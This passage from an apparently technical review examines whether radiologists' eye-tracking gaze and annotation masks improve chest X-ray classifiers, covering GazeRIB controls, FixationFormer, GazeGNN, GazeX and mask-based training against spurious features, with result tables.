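| The 80 original X-rays, repeated 71 times | Hiding parts of the X-ray helps, apart from the extra training |
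| X-rays with the same amount hidden at random | The position or shape of the visible area matters |
| X-rays with an automatic outline of the heart and lungs | Gaze adds something to basic anatomy |
| X-rays with masks recorded for other X-rays | Gaze contains information about the individual patient |

Swapping the masks between patients is the most demanding of these tests. It preserves the masks' size, their smooth edges, each reader's habits and the tendency to look at the centre, and removes only the link between each X-ray and where someone looked on it. The swaps should stay within the same severity grade, because if experts look around more when the disease is severe, a mask from a different grade would mislead the network.

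Another comparison is needed to separate the effect of having more readers from the effect of having more images. Every model could train on 720 images, nine for each X-ray. For some models, one expert would supply all nine masks for each X-ray. For the others, all eight experts would contribute, with one supplying two masks. If the mixed set still did better, the variety of readers would be the likely reason.

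Gaze data should also be compared with ordinary labels that take a similar number of readings. The experts produced 5,685 usable readings of only 80 X-rays, and the resulting networks reached an average AUC of 0.71 on the four-grade task. In the study by Zandehshahvar and colleagues, a network trained on 1,000 labelled X-rays reached 0.94 on the same scale. If five radiologists graded each of those X-rays, the labels took about 5,000 readings. The comparison is rough because the test images and networks were different, but the gap is large. Recording gaze makes more sense during routine work, where each reading covers a new patient and produces a label anyway.

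### Gaze as an extra input

Another approach gives the model a radiologist's gaze when it makes a prediction, as well as during training. In *FixationFormer*, Beckmann and Risse (2026) describe each fixation by its position, start time and duration, and feed the sequence into a transformer along with the X-ray. They compared models that received only the gaze, only the image, or both. The table shows accuracy on three public datasets, averaged over five runs. For models that received both, it shows results from the more consistent of their two ways of combining gaze and image.

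| Input | CXR-Gaze (three diagnoses) | SIIM-ACR (collapsed lung or not) | REFLACX (several findings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze only | 60.0% | 79.2% | 50.6% |
| Image only | 81.5% | 86.3% | 64.9% |
| Both | 84.1% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

Gaze data helped on two datasets but not on the third, where the gaze-only model always gave the more common answer.

The model scored 60% on CXR-Gaze without seeing an X-ray, well above the roughly 33% expected from guessing. A radiologist's gaze evidently reveals something about what she finds in the image, so a model that receives her gaze may be receiving part of her diagnosis. That could be useful in a system that works alongside her, but the result does not show that the regions she looked at are accurate attributions.

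This finding also suggests a risk for GazeRIB. If the shape of the visible area reveals the severity grade, a network can learn to predict the grade from that shape during the first stage. The shape would be a spurious feature, since it disappears when the network receives complete X-rays.

Beckmann and Risse also found that an earlier success with gaze depended on how the final model was chosen. GazeGNN, published in 2024, reported an accuracy of 83.2% on CXR-Gaze, with training stopped at the point where accuracy on the test images was highest. When Beckmann and Risse did the same, they got 82.9%. When they chose the stopping point on separate images, accuracy fell to 71.0%. Setting those images aside also left fewer for training, which may explain part of the drop. Their own model, which doesn't use gaze, fell much less, from 88.0% to 84.1%.

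### Learning to look like a radiologist

Lee and colleagues trained a model called GazeX to reproduce where radiologists look and in what order, and then to write reports and answer questions about X-rays. It doesn't require gaze recordings once it is in use. The locations it predicted correlated with those of radiologists at 0.63 both horizontally and vertically. Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model that the researchers had trained on boxes around the same gaze clusters, reached 0.44 horizontally and 0.37 vertically.

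These correlations measure how well the model imitates radiologists, and they would be just as high if the radiologists looked in the wrong places. Lee and colleagues provide more relevant evidence from a test in which they removed parts of the training. Leaving out any of three gaze-based components made the model's reports less accurate, especially the components that teach the path of the gaze and the order of the findings. But each removal takes away a whole training task as well as the gaze data in it. They did not train a version on gaze paths recorded for other X-rays, which would have kept the tasks but removed the information about where radiologists looked on each image.

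### Correct masks and misleading heatmaps

Viviano and colleagues tested masks on X-rays where they had created a spurious feature. In one task, networks had to recognise enlarged hearts in X-rays from two collections. In training, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from one collection, and in testing 90% came from the other. A network that had learned to recognise the collection would therefore do badly in testing. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the X-ray, where the two collections differed visibly.

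The other task was to recognise pneumonia. The spurious feature was whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front, and the masks were boxes around the areas with signs of pneumonia.

The researchers compared several ways of using the masks. One trained the network only on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. Another, ActDiff, penalised the network if its internal representation of the full image differed from that of the masked image. GradMask and Ross and colleagues' penalty discouraged large gradients outside the mask. In the table, "overlap" is the Jaccard index between the mask and the pixels that most influenced the network's prediction, measured after the shift.

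| Training | Heart: AUC without shift | Heart: AUC with shift | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC without shift | Pneumonia: AUC with shift | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked images only | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
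| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Most of the methods helped when there was a shift, but without one the masks brought no meaningful gain and sometimes did serious harm. For pneumonia under a shift, the network trained on labels alone scored 0.20, far below the 0.50 expected from guessing, because the clue it had learned was now associated with the opposite label. ActDiff raised the score to 0.68.

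But the networks whose heatmaps best matched the masks did not generalise best. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff had the highest AUC and the lowest overlap. On an artificial dataset, where the spurious feature was a small box in a corner, accuracy had risen with overlap. Viviano and colleagues conclude that the causes of poor generalisation may not always be in a specific part of the image.

In the pneumonia task, for example, the direction of the beam changes the appearance of the whole chest, including the area inside the radiologist's box. The box can therefore mark the pneumonia correctly and still contain the spurious feature. Viviano and colleagues add that a network can learn to detect a pattern inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns outside it.

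The low overlap may also be due to errors in the heatmaps. Saporta and colleagues point out that when a heatmap misses a finding, it is unclear whether the model relied on the wrong region or the heatmap misrepresented the model. The low overlap is therefore better evidence against judging a network by its heatmap than against training it with masks.

It is also unclear how much the radiologists' knowledge contributed to the gains. The circle used for enlarged hearts required no knowledge of any particular patient, yet it raised the AUC from 0.70 to as much as 0.77. For pneumonia, the researchers did not test boxes in the wrong places, and they left random masking out of the study because it gives no control over what a network learns.

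Training only on masked images is the closest of these methods to GazeRIB's first stage. Without a shift, the pneumonia network trained this way did no better than guessing, probably because it never learned to handle complete X-rays. GazeRIB's second stage, which trains a new head on complete X-rays, may have prevented the same drop in performance in its convolutional networks.
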